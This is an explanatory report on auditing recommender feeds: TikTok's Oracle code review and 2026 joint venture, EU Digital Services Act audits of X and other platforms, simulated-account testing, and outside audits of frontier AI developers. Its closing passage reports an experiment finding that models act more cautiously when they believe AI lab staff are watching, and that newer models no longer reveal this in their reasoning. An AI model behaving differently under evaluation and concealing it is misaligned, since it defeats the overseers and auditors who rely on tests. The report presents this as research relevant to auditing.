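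The government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* observes that American policymakers treated the danger as a structural possibility and did not try to estimate its probability. TikTok argued that its draft agreement would have dealt with the danger without a sale. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Judge Douglas Ginsburg replied that accepting this argument would mean overriding the government's assessment of the risk. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data TikTok collects, so it did not have to decide whether fear of a manipulated feed would have justified the law on its own.

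President Trump chose not to enforce the ban, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture with mostly American investors. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) notes that the result looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

### From source code to the feed

TikTok did not wait for the government's signature before putting much of its plan into practice. The draft agreement and TikTok's *Facts Matter* (2025) together describe the following route for an update:

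1. ByteDance's engineers send new code to a "transparency centre", and it stays out of the American service until Oracle has reviewed it.
2. Analysts compare the code with the last approved version, run automated scans and read selected parts by hand.
3. Oracle's own build system turns the reviewed code into the app and the server software.
4. USDS staff put the result into service in Oracle's cloud.
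5. They train the recommender there on data from American users.

By February 2025 there were five transparency centres in the United States, Britain and Australia, with more than 100 analysts. USDS had over 2,000 employees. Data from American users stayed in Oracle's cloud by default, and only approved USDS staff could see it. Monitored gateways controlled what entered and left. Under the draft agreement, Oracle could block any unexpected traffic at its sole discretion.

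The draft still allowed USDS to send ByteDance business totals and scrambled versions of usernames or phone numbers, which the global service needs to route traffic. TikTok's expert witness Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department official, considered the scrambling exceptionally hard to reverse without the secret key. Control of that key is essential because someone with it could use a computer to quickly try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers.

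The build system matters because reviewers read source code, but computers run the program built from it. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. The package that users downloaded contained the script that activated the back door, but the public source repository did not, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. Oracle's build system should prevent this kind of substitution if it works as TikTok describes. In its account, TikTok mentions no cryptographic proof that would let anyone else confirm that it does.

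### Two billion lines

The Justice Department doubted that anyone could finish reviewing TikTok's source code. David Newman, a senior official in its National Security Division, told the court that ByteDance had said in 2022 that the code contained two billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years even if the code did not change, and ByteDance updates it regularly. The two-billion figure covers the whole platform, most of which has nothing to do with ranking, although Markey has since applied it to TikTok's algorithms alone.

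Much of the review has to be automated. A careful human reviewer reads perhaps 300 lines of code an hour. At 1,600 working hours a year, two billion lines would take about 4,200 person-years, or 42 years for a team of 100. Oracle therefore cannot have meant that people would read all the code in three years.

TikTok's witnesses replied that nobody reviews software that way. Simkins pointed out that the TikTok app for iPhones had only 18.6 million lines. At the same reading speed, 100 people could read them in less than five months. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days to finish its first review of all the code. Oracle would have compared copies of open-source software with the public originals, scanned the rest automatically and read only selected portions by hand. After that, reviewers would mainly have had to examine changes. ByteDance would also have supplied a list of every module,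 and a separate inspector would have checked Oracle's work.

William Farrell, the security chief of USDS, added that Oracle could start with the riskiest code. Steven Weber, another expert for TikTok, objected to Newman's remark that "perfect review" was impossible. He said that no technology company meets that standard and that the government does not ask American companies to try.

This is a good answer to the objection about size. Banks and armies also rely on software that nobody has read in full, and a reviewer looking for a secret connection to Beijing can concentrate on the parts that send data. But sampling cannot show that the code contains no hidden manipulation, because the skipped parts might contain some, and an attacker who knows the reviewers' priorities can put it where they are unlikely to look.

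By Oracle's estimate, a review that began in early 2023 could have covered all the original code by early 2026. *Facts Matter* does not report whether Oracle was on schedule, how many problems the analysts had found or whether they had ever stopped an update.

### Curation that looks the same either way

Newman's second objection would hold even if Oracle had unlimited time. TikTok staff can "heat" a video, which means manually putting it into more people's feeds, and viewers cannot tell that this has happened. Heating has ordinary commercial uses, such as promoting a popular singer, but a Chinese official could also use it, through ByteDance, to promote a video that suited Beijing. The code would be identical in both cases, so Newman concluded that a review "would not and could not" establish that staff would use the feature for benign ends.

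He also said that engineers in China had built an internal search tool that could suppress posts containing certain words. Some of its rules applied only to users in China, but others may have applied elsewhere. In 2022, TikTok was investigating whether anyone had used them in the United States. A code reviewer would see a program that hides posts containing listed words, which every platform needs to block spam. The harm would come from the list, which staff can usually change without changing the code.

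According to Simkins, each campaign to promote videos through heating has an identification number. Under the draft agreement, USDS would have had to approve that number before any American saw the videos. Oracle and an outside monitor would then have compared the records with TikTok's written policy. This would have made heating one of the most closely watched parts of the feed, with reviewers relying on logs instead of code.

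Logs show who promoted a video, but the reviewer still has to judge why. If the policy allows staff to promote newsworthy videos, a clip criticising an American alliance may qualify, whatever the motive of the person who chose it. Simkins did not claim that reviewers would solve this problem. He told the court that the purpose of reviewing the recommender's code was to stop outsiders from secretly manipulating it once it was running, not necessarily to inspect how it makes decisions.

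Newman thought the finished feed would not reveal manipulation either, since a video may spread because Americans like it, because TikTok's editors consider it newsworthy or because China asked for it. Suppose, for example, that videos about Taiwan normally fill 2% of the places in American feeds, and a hidden change cuts this to 1.8%. In a random sample of 100,000 places, chance alone would typically move the share by about 0.04 percentage points, so an auditor would easily notice the drop of 0.2 points. But public interest in Taiwan can also fall by a tenth in a quiet week, and the auditor could not tell which of the two had caused the drop.

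A reviewer with access to the system could do better by running the old and new versions of the recommender on the same million requests. Public interest would be the same in both runs, so any difference would come from the update. The test would not reveal a bias already in the old version, and somebody would still have to decide which differences matter. But it would show how the update changes recommendations, which a reviewer cannot learn from reading the code, and it resembles what Oracle already does when it compares new code with approved code.

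### The joint venture of January 2026

The three managing investors, each with 15%, are Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and smaller investors hold the rest. The founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, promises safeguards that closely resemble those in the 2022 draft. Outside experts are to audit and certify the venture's privacy and cybersecurity programme against established standards. The announcement does not promise the same for how the recommender ranks videos.

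The table compares the published terms of the two arrangements.

| | Draft agreement of August 2022 | Joint venture as announced in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of USDS | ByteDance, through TikTok's American company | Outside investors 80.1%, ByteDance 19.9% |
| Board | Three directors approved by the American government, none from ByteDance or TikTok | Seven directors, including TikTok's global chief executive and an Oracle executive |
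| Code review | Oracle reviews, and a separate inspector checks its work | The venture reviews, and Oracle assists |
| Reports on compliance | Oracle reports regularly to the government | Transparency reports, with no details given |
| Government's power to intervene | It can order Oracle to stop downloads and updates after certain violations | Not mentioned |

ByteDance has given up most of the ownership, which was the main purpose of the law. But the published checks on the code are weaker than those the Justice Department rejected as insufficient. The companies' unpublished contracts may contain stronger terms.

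The law also called for an end to any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American app. Fortune (2026) reported when the deal closed that the venture nevertheless uses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm under licence. Markey has asked whether ByteDance handed over a copy of the code once or continues to supply and oversee it. The difference matters to reviewers because a single copy would get safer as people examined it, while each update would bring in new code from a company they distrust. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of China, has urged Congress to demand the licence terms.

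Advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States also remain with TikTok's global business. In November 2026, etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that the head of the American shop answers to ByteDance's head of e-commerce, and that six of the shop's seven category managers had worked in China. TikTok replied that the shop's leadership had hardly changed in more than a year.

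The division of responsibilities matters more than a manager's career in China, which is not evidence of interference with the feed. TikTok Shop sells through creators' videos and livestreams, and advertisements also compete for viewers' attention. The announcement gives the venture authority over content moderation and ByteDance's side authority over advertising, but it doesn't specify who decides how often a sponsored or shopping video appears. Certifying the feed would first require settling who makes that decision.

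### Oracle as owner and reviewer

Oracle now owns part of the venture, has a seat on its board, stores its data and helps to review its code. If the analysts found a serious flaw in an update that was expected to raise revenue, reporting it could cost their employer money. Oracle also has good reasons to be strict, because a proven case of Chinese manipulation would damage both its investment and its long-standing business with the American government. Outsiders cannot tell which motive is stronger. Any certifier with a financial stake in what it certifies has the same conflict of interest, though few certifiers hold that stake as part owners.

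Under the 2022 draft, Oracle would have been a government-approved outside contractor. Its new role is less clear. Markey (2026) asked Oracle in May whether its employees would review code themselves or only confirm that the venture had done so, and complained that the company had repeatedly refused to brief his staff.

The change of owners also creates a risk that the safeguards were not designed to address. Some of the investors have close ties to President Trump, and Chatham House's *Deal reached on TikTok* (2026) describes fears that they will use the platform to promote a political agenda sympathetic to him. Reviewers may look for Chinese interference honestly and well, but if the owners wanted to favour one American party, the reviewers would be working for the people they ought to be checking. A code review therefore needs to specify whose interference it is meant to detect, just as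 a security certificate specifies an attacker.

### What retraining can remove

The venture has promised to "retrain, test, and update" the recommender on data from American users. Retraining could remove a bias that ByteDance had trained into the old model. Whether it does depends on details that the venture has not disclosed.

Engineers can start with random numbers, so that nothing in the old model survives directly, or they can adjust ByteDance's model, which is quicker and cheaper but may preserve some of the old behaviour. The data can also carry over a bias. Americans can react only to videos they have seen, so if the old feed rarely showed videos about Tibet, the new model would have few reactions to learn from and might keep ranking such videos low. Engineers can reduce this effect by showing some videos at random and training the model on the reactions, but viewers then see more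 videos that do not interest them.

Retraining changes only the learned model, not the formula that combines predictions, the lists of banned words or the heating tool. Markey asked which models the venture would retrain, with what kinds of data and by when. It is also unclear how much of the retraining would be new, because Farrell told the court in August 2024 that USDS was already training the recommender on American data in Oracle's cloud. He is now the joint venture's chief security officer, so he should be able to explain what would change.

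### The urgent patch

A thorough review delays every update, including the ones that close security holes. In his letter to the venture, Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change to the algorithm inside a critical security patch. The venture would have to either release the patch immediately and risk letting in the malicious change, or hold it back while attackers exploited the hole.

How bad the choice is depends largely on the size of the patch. One person can read a 40-line fix in minutes, but 40,000 changed lines would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. The venture could therefore refuse security patches that arrive mixed with other changes, and treat any patch that touches the ranking code as suspicious. That would defeat the crudest version of the attack, but it would not help if the hole really was in the ranking code, or if a few harmless-looking lines had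 a hidden effect.

Another option is to release the patch provisionally, finish the review within days and restore the old version if reviewers find something wrong. For a feed, this may be acceptable, since a few days of slightly altered ranking would probably do limited harm outside an election campaign. But restoring the old software does not bring back data that has already left the country. Provisionally releasing a patch to a frontier AI model's controls would be much more dangerous, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

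The safest solution is for the venture's engineers to write urgent fixes themselves. They would need to know the code as well as ByteDance's engineers do, which is difficult with a system of this size. Writing fixes may also be impossible if the licence forbids changes. Markey asked both companies to explain by 18 June 2026 how the venture would release urgent patches during a review and what safeguards would apply, but neither appears to have published a reply.

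### Questions from Congress

The House of Representatives has not had public answers either. In July, AsiaOne's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* reported that Farrell would appear before the Select Committee on China on 15 September. On 3 September the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, announced in its *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions on its Algorithm's Ties* (2026) that the company had withdrawn after five months of negotiations. He said TikTok had cited unrelated lawsuits over child safety. Such lawsuits give a company an ordinary legal reason to avoid public questioning, so the withdrawal does not show that TikTok is hiding Chinese influence.

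A public round table is now due on 15 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *The Information*. Lawmakers plan to ask about possible Chinese influence on the algorithm and about the protection of American data. The most useful details would include when reviewers finished reviewing the original code, how many updates they have rejected, and how long a review takes on average.

Markey's draft TikTok Transparency and Data Security Act would require transparency about the content that the platform displays and promotes. Senator Markey's office (2026) describes the bill as a way to address the risks of ByteDance's ownership without a ban. These disclosures would be more directly relevant to heating than another review of the source code.

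TikTok's defenders are right that none of its large competitors has accepted as much outside scrutiny. Simkins argued that the draft agreement would have given the government and trusted outsiders more insight into TikTok than into any other major social network in the country. Users of American platforms have no comparable protection from a foreign agent on the platform's staff, or from its owner.

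### X's published code

X, then called Twitter, took the opposite approach on 31 March 2023 and published much of its recommendation system's code for anyone to read. It withheld the training data, the weights of the trained models and any code that it thought would put users' safety or privacy at risk. In April 2023, the published ranking formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

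Readers also found that the code labelled posts according to whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Engineers said the labels were only used to collect statistics, and the company quickly deleted them. Publishing the code succeeded here, because a private reviewer might have accepted the engineers' explanation and told nobody. Publication still had limits, because readers could see that the company was counting how well Musk's posts did, but not what managers did with the figures.

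X then rarely updated the public copy for more than two years, while it continued to change the live feed. The August 2026 release is more informative because it includes the current multipliers. But without the trained model and a user's history, a reader still cannot work out which of two posts that user will see first. A public repository also does not prove that X's servers run the same code, or that they run it without extra rules.

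Oracle's analysts can see more than people who read X's published code, including the kinds of code that X withheld in 2023, and they work inside the process that produces the running software. But the public has to trust the analysts. Readers of X's code are independent of the company and can publish whatever they find, but they have to trust X that the code is complete and in use.

Neither method replaces measuring the feed itself. X's ranking code had been public for months when Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment in the summer of 2023, but they still had to record what real users saw to discover that the ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one.

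## Yearly audits of feeds under European law

Every year, the operators of the largest feeds in the European Union must pay an outside firm to audit their compliance with the Digital Services Act. The audits cover many more feeds than Oracle's code review, but the auditors look much less closely at how each feed works. They give an opinion on whether a company met its legal duties over the past year and do not certify any component. Companies have published two full cycles of reports and began publishing a third in late November 2026.

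### How an Article 37 audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of the platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The platform chooses and pays its auditor. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which the accounting firm BDO completed for X in 2025, sets out the rules meant to keep auditors independent. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

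The auditor tests each duty in the DSA's third chapter separately. BDO counted 75 requirements for X, from giving the authorities a contact address to assessing and reducing systemic risks. Some platforms have also signed EU codes of conduct on hate speech or disinformation, and their auditors check those promises too. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the audits cover the disinformation code for the first time in the 2026 cycle.

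Most auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list its five techniques for gathering evidence. The examples here apply them to one DSA duty, which is to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them:

- inspection, which means reading documents, settings or samples of code, such as the policy that promises the option;
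- observation, which means watching staff carry out a process, such as checking the option after an update;
- inquiry, which means asking people, usually managers, how the option works;
- confirmation, which means getting supporting evidence directly from a third party;
- re-performance, which means repeating a procedure independently, for example by switching the option on and seeing whether the feed changes.

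The only checks BDO describes for this duty are questioning X's staff and inspecting material that the public version of its report does not name. BDO concluded that every recommender system offered such an option, but the report describes no test of whether a user who chose the option saw different posts.

The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance". FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the previous audit of X, defines this as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". FTI followed standards for IT auditors instead of ISAE 3000. Under either set of standards, the phrase expresses the auditor's professional judgement and, unlike a safety integrity level, does not correspond to a failure rate.

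For each requirement, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why in the report. Any opinion other than "positive" should come with recommendations and a deadline. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report, in which it either describes how it will follow the recommendations or justifies doing something else. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. The Commission also receives the audit report. The auditor cannot fine anyone or force a change.

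### Why nearly every platform fails overall

The table shows the results of the first two cycles, as reported in Compact. The percentages come from a benchmark by the accounting firm KPMG (2026). According to the benchmark, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their first reports by December 2025.

| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with published reports | 19 | 23 |
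| Negative overall | 18 | 19 of the 21 whose overall result Compact gives |
| Single requirements: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single requirements: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single requirements: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one requirement. A platform that faces 75 requirements, with an independent 6% chance of failing each, has about a 1% chance (0.94⁷⁵) of passing them all. If the chance of failing each requirement fell to 1%, more than half of platforms would still receive a negative opinion. Real failures probably cluster, because a company with a weak compliance department tends to fail several requirements at once. This makes it possible for a few other companies to pass them all. Wikipedia avoided a negative opinion in 2024. In 2025, the adult video site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion,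 and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for comparing platforms. A company that publishes an incomplete transparency report gets the same result as one that ignores the risks its feed poses to children. A certificate for a whole control subsystem would have the same weakness if a single fault in any component were enough to fail it.

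Compact describes the change in these percentages between the cycles as a measurable improvement in compliance. Some of it may be, but some could also come from auditors withholding more opinions. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out requirements on which auditors withheld an opinion. Auditors mostly withhold opinions where the Commission is already investigating, which is where breaches are most likely. If an auditor replaces three negative opinions with three withheld ones, the negative share falls even though the platform has changed nothing. KPMG is also not a neutral observer, since it audits TikTok.

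### Different tests of the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared four audits from the first cycle. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table summarises how the auditors tested three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed selects posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the year |
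| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported validating the system that tells minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy | Accepted the age that users state; the platforms show known minors no ads | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| Target no ads with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

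EY used one method for YouTube and another for Meta's two platforms, so methods vary even within a single audit firm. This inconsistency can change the result. Suppose a user switches off personalisation and only one post in a hundred changes. The platform would pass under EY's Meta method because the switch is easy to find. It might also pass under the YouTube method because the recommendations did change. It would fail the second only if the auditor had set a minimum effect in advance, and none of the reports gives one.

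The comparison also suggests that a platform can fare worse when its auditor is open about the limits of its evidence. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion for an age check whose accuracy it did not publish. However, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, and EY's figures may be in a confidential annex. They also could not verify that the auditors had carried out the tests they described.

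KPMG could not assess every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year. ISAE 3000 comes from financial auditing, where a control that works in March will usually still work in June unless somebody changes it. A recommender system, however, can change each time it is retrained. KPMG could have used a protected log of updates to see what changed and when, though not how each change affected users.

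Auditors can also end up relying on false information from the system they are auditing. TikTok gives users reasons for its recommendations, such as "You commented on similar videos". Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment in which TikTok gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who used such labels to check whether TikTok explains its feed honestly would be checking one claim by TikTok against another. Auditors therefore need evidence from outside the platform, although the experiment does not show that KPMG made this mistake.

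### Procedure in place of risk

The most important duties for society-critical feeds are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first cycle and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They checked whether the platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a countermeasure and met the law's formal requirements in its paperwork. Most of the auditors' opinions were positive or positive with comments.

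A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU after launching it without this assessment. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is necessary. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had one, because that would have required deciding how large an impact is critical. The law gives no threshold, so auditors largely leave platforms to set the standard themselves. BDO's report on X, for example, lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks among X's own responsibilities.

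Auditors often give no opinion on the most disputed duties. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises them in many cases to withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating because, it says, the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. According to Albert, auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first cycle, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no opinion on some of their duties under Articles 34 and 35. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA permits this, but as of the end of 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

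The coalition's reason is weak, because financial auditors also work without seeing everything a regulator has, and a report can state which evidence the auditor lacked. If auditors stay silent during an investigation, the question may go unanswered for years. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission's "rabbit hole" case against TikTok partly concerns a failure to assess that risk. An auditor could have checked for this failure in 2024.

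### X and its two auditors

In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into X, including how it managed systemic risks. FTI began its audit of X in March 2024 and still gave opinions on the duties under investigation. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in the first cycle to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk.

FTI Consulting found that X had not assessed the risks of each recommender system. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI criticised it for not also assessing the risks of leaving the posts up. X judged its safeguards by how much banned content users reported after its own systems had missed it. This is a poor measure of hidden manipulation because users cannot report manipulation they do not notice.

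X accepted some of FTI's smaller recommendations, such as fixing a faulty route to its contact forms. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) rejects the recommendations on systemic risk, on the grounds that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. X also refused to introduce stronger age checks, pointing out that the DSA does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

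The argument about age checks has a basis in the law. The argument about systemic risk is weaker, because it would allow any platform under investigation to ignore its auditor for years. The Commission may read Article 34 differently from FTI, but it is hard to see how any reading could excuse X from assessing its recommender systems.

X then hired BDO. Of the 19 companies' services that had gone through two cycles, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO followed the industry guidance and withheld its opinion on the ten requirements under investigation. For another 14, nothing had happened during the year that BDO could test, so it examined only the design of X's procedures. It gave favourable opinions on those 14 and on the remaining 51.

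BDO nevertheless labelled its overall opinion "negative", because it could not assess the ten disputed requirements. Under the rules BDO quotes, an overall negative requires at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had reached none. A reader who saw only the overall opinions would think that X had failed both audits in the same way. X (2025) replied that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments", and it had nothing to implement because BDO had made no recommendations.

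The table compares the two auditors' findings with the Commission's.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through the design of the service | Insufficient controls | No opinion | Breach |
| Keep a public archive of ads | Compliant, but awkward to search | No opinion | Breach |
| Assess systemic risks from recommender systems and other features | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |
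| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |
| Keep the documents behind risk assessments | No conclusion, because FTI could not verify that X had kept them | Positive | Not under investigation |

Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor likely to withhold its opinions. The sequence of events supports this but does not prove it, because the DSA lets platforms change auditors and BDO did what most auditors do. Whatever the motive, the change of auditor removed independent criticism of how X manages the risks of its feed.

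FTI was sometimes more lenient than the regulator. It considered the ad archive compliant, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive was hard to use. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence for another breach, the blue checkmarks that X sold to subscribers as a sign of verified status. The Commission calculated that X's human reviewers had spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. According to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026), the case relied on X's internal documents and several sets of evidence from civil society groups. FTI, by contrast, reported that X's concerns about commercial and legal confidentiality had limited the evidence it could collect.

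An incident soon afterwards showed why a complete risk assessment matters. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people from ordinary photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In 2024 FTI had recommended that X assess all current elements of the platform, but X had declined. Following that advice would have made it much harder for X to leave Grok out, though it might not have prevented the abuse.

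### Pornhub and the reports of 2026

FTI also audits Pornhub, which has responded differently to criticism. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site. It argued that doing so would push visitors towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk, but FTI rejected that reasoning.

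Pornhub kept its auditor after an unfavourable opinion, so a critical firm does not always lose the client. However, Pornhub did not change the policy at issue. Platforms face no automatic penalty for dismissing an auditor or ignoring its opinion, and a platform that disagrees can wait to see whether the Commission acts.

Some companies had yet to publish their 2026 reports by early December, so it is too soon to compare the overall results with those of earlier cycles. But most companies now measure their own practice against the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission issued in July 2025, according to Scott and Jahangir. The guidelines state that asking users for their age is no longer enough. They are not binding, but they give auditors a common benchmark that did not exist when EY accepted users' stated ages in 2024. Auditors still have no benchmark as specific for a feed's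 effects on elections or public debate.

The audits will also soon cover frontier AI. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. OpenAI will therefore need a yearly audit of ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA. The law has no specific requirements for protecting a model's weights or testing its most dangerous abilities.

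### Audits with simulated accounts

An auditor can avoid relying on a platform's documents by observing what its feed does. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated accounts, which researchers and journalists already use. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated TikTok's recommendations in this way in 2021. Such an audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a precise question about the feed.
2. The auditor designs user profiles, each with an age, a location, interests and a routine.
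3. Software or paid volunteers follow the routines and record everything the platform shows them.
4. The auditor counts how often the content in question appears and compares the groups.

Solarova and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an audit to test the ban on profiling minors for ads. The auditor would create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same mix of interests. Each account would watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor would then count the ads that matched its interests. With 200 accounts, the viewing would total up to 4,000 hours, which is practical only with software.

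They would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer matching ads than the older ones. That inference is unsafe because a small test can miss a real difference, and a platform that profiled nobody would fail by showing both groups similar numbers of matching ads. It would be better to compare the minors with each other. If the platform ignores their interests, 15-year-olds who usually watch fitness videos should see no more fitness ads than those who usually watch gaming videos. The auditor would have to show both groups the same videos while counting ads, because a platform can match an ad to the video on the screen without profiling anyone.

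Simulated accounts could also provide the test missing from BDO's report on X. Suppose 50 accounts read about football for two weeks and 50 read about cooking, without following anyone, and all of them then choose the feed without profiling. If football still fills 30% of the football accounts' feeds but only 5% of the cooking accounts' feeds, the option does not work. The auditor could repeat the test every month to find out whether the option stopped working after an update.

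Testing with simulated accounts has serious limits. Software does not behave like a person, and a platform that recognises test accounts could treat them differently. The auditor has to build new tools for each platform and can simulate only a tiny fraction of possible users. Results are hard to reproduce, as with the earlier tests of TikTok. The auditor also cannot learn from simulated accounts who can change the ranking, how well the company protects its data or whether managers read the risk assessments. Solarova and colleagues therefore want these tests to supplement conventional audits.

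### Data for outside researchers

A simulated account shows what a feed might do to a user, but researchers need the platform's own data to learn how often the same thing happens to real people. Under Article 40 of the DSA, they can request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. They can also request non-public data, but they must first qualify as "vetted" researchers, and the data must help them study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against those risks.

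The Commission adopted detailed rules for vetted researchers in July 2025 and launched a portal for applications. The national regulator where the platform is based (Ireland's, for X) sends the request to the company. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it may do only if it does not have the data or if providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. FTI Consulting noticed in 2024 that X's internal instructions left out this last duty, and X corrected them. Checking documents works well for finding this kind of fault.

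Neither FTI nor BDO could test how X handled real requests from vetted researchers, because X had not received any by the end of June 2025. The 2026 audits are the first to cover a period in which the new rules existed. Compact expects these rules to make audits of data access more precise, because they set technical conditions that an auditor can compare a platform's conduct against.

Enforcement has so far gone further on public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X for three breaches, one of which was restricting researchers' access to such data. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access. TikTok avoided a fine over its ad archive by making binding commitments, including one to update the archive within 24 hours.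 eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* adds that the Commission's separate investigation into researchers' access to TikTok's data remained open.

Non-public data could settle questions that documents and simulated accounts cannot. An account simulating a 14-year-old might show that TikTok's feed can deliver 50 sad videos in a row. Viewing records could show whether this happens to one teenager in ten or one in 100,000, which a regulator needs to know to judge how serious the risk is. Even complete viewing records would not show whether the videos made anyone sadder. To find that out, researchers would have to track users' wellbeing or run an experiment, as Gauthier and colleagues did to study political opinions on X.

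The platform still supplies the data, so researchers could face the same circularity as an auditor who trusts TikTok's labels. They can reduce it by running simulated accounts, saving everything shown to them, and then requesting the platform's records for the same accounts. Any video missing from the records would show that the data are incomplete.

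## How outside auditors could examine frontier AI developers

The Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right to see a platform's data and enter its premises. Outsiders who want to examine how a frontier AI developer handles its most dangerous models have no comparable right yet, so what they learn depends on what the developer agrees to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Audits that meet this definition barely existed at the end of 2025.

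### What each kind of access reveals

Public documents are the easiest evidence to get. The most useful are a developer's safety framework, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and the system card it publishes with each new model. An outsider can compare these documents between companies and look for contradictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) compared leading developers this way, using largely public information, and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. But documents cannot establish whether staff follow the rules. System cards also often omit how outside testers worked, and sometimes do not name them.

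A user with an ordinary account who asks a model how to grow a virus and gets no answer cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. An auditor who can switch off the filter learns how the model would respond if the filter failed. The auditor can also compare several versions of the model and read the reasoning it generates before it answers.

A model may still answer differently in a test than in ordinary use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised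 the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to spot.

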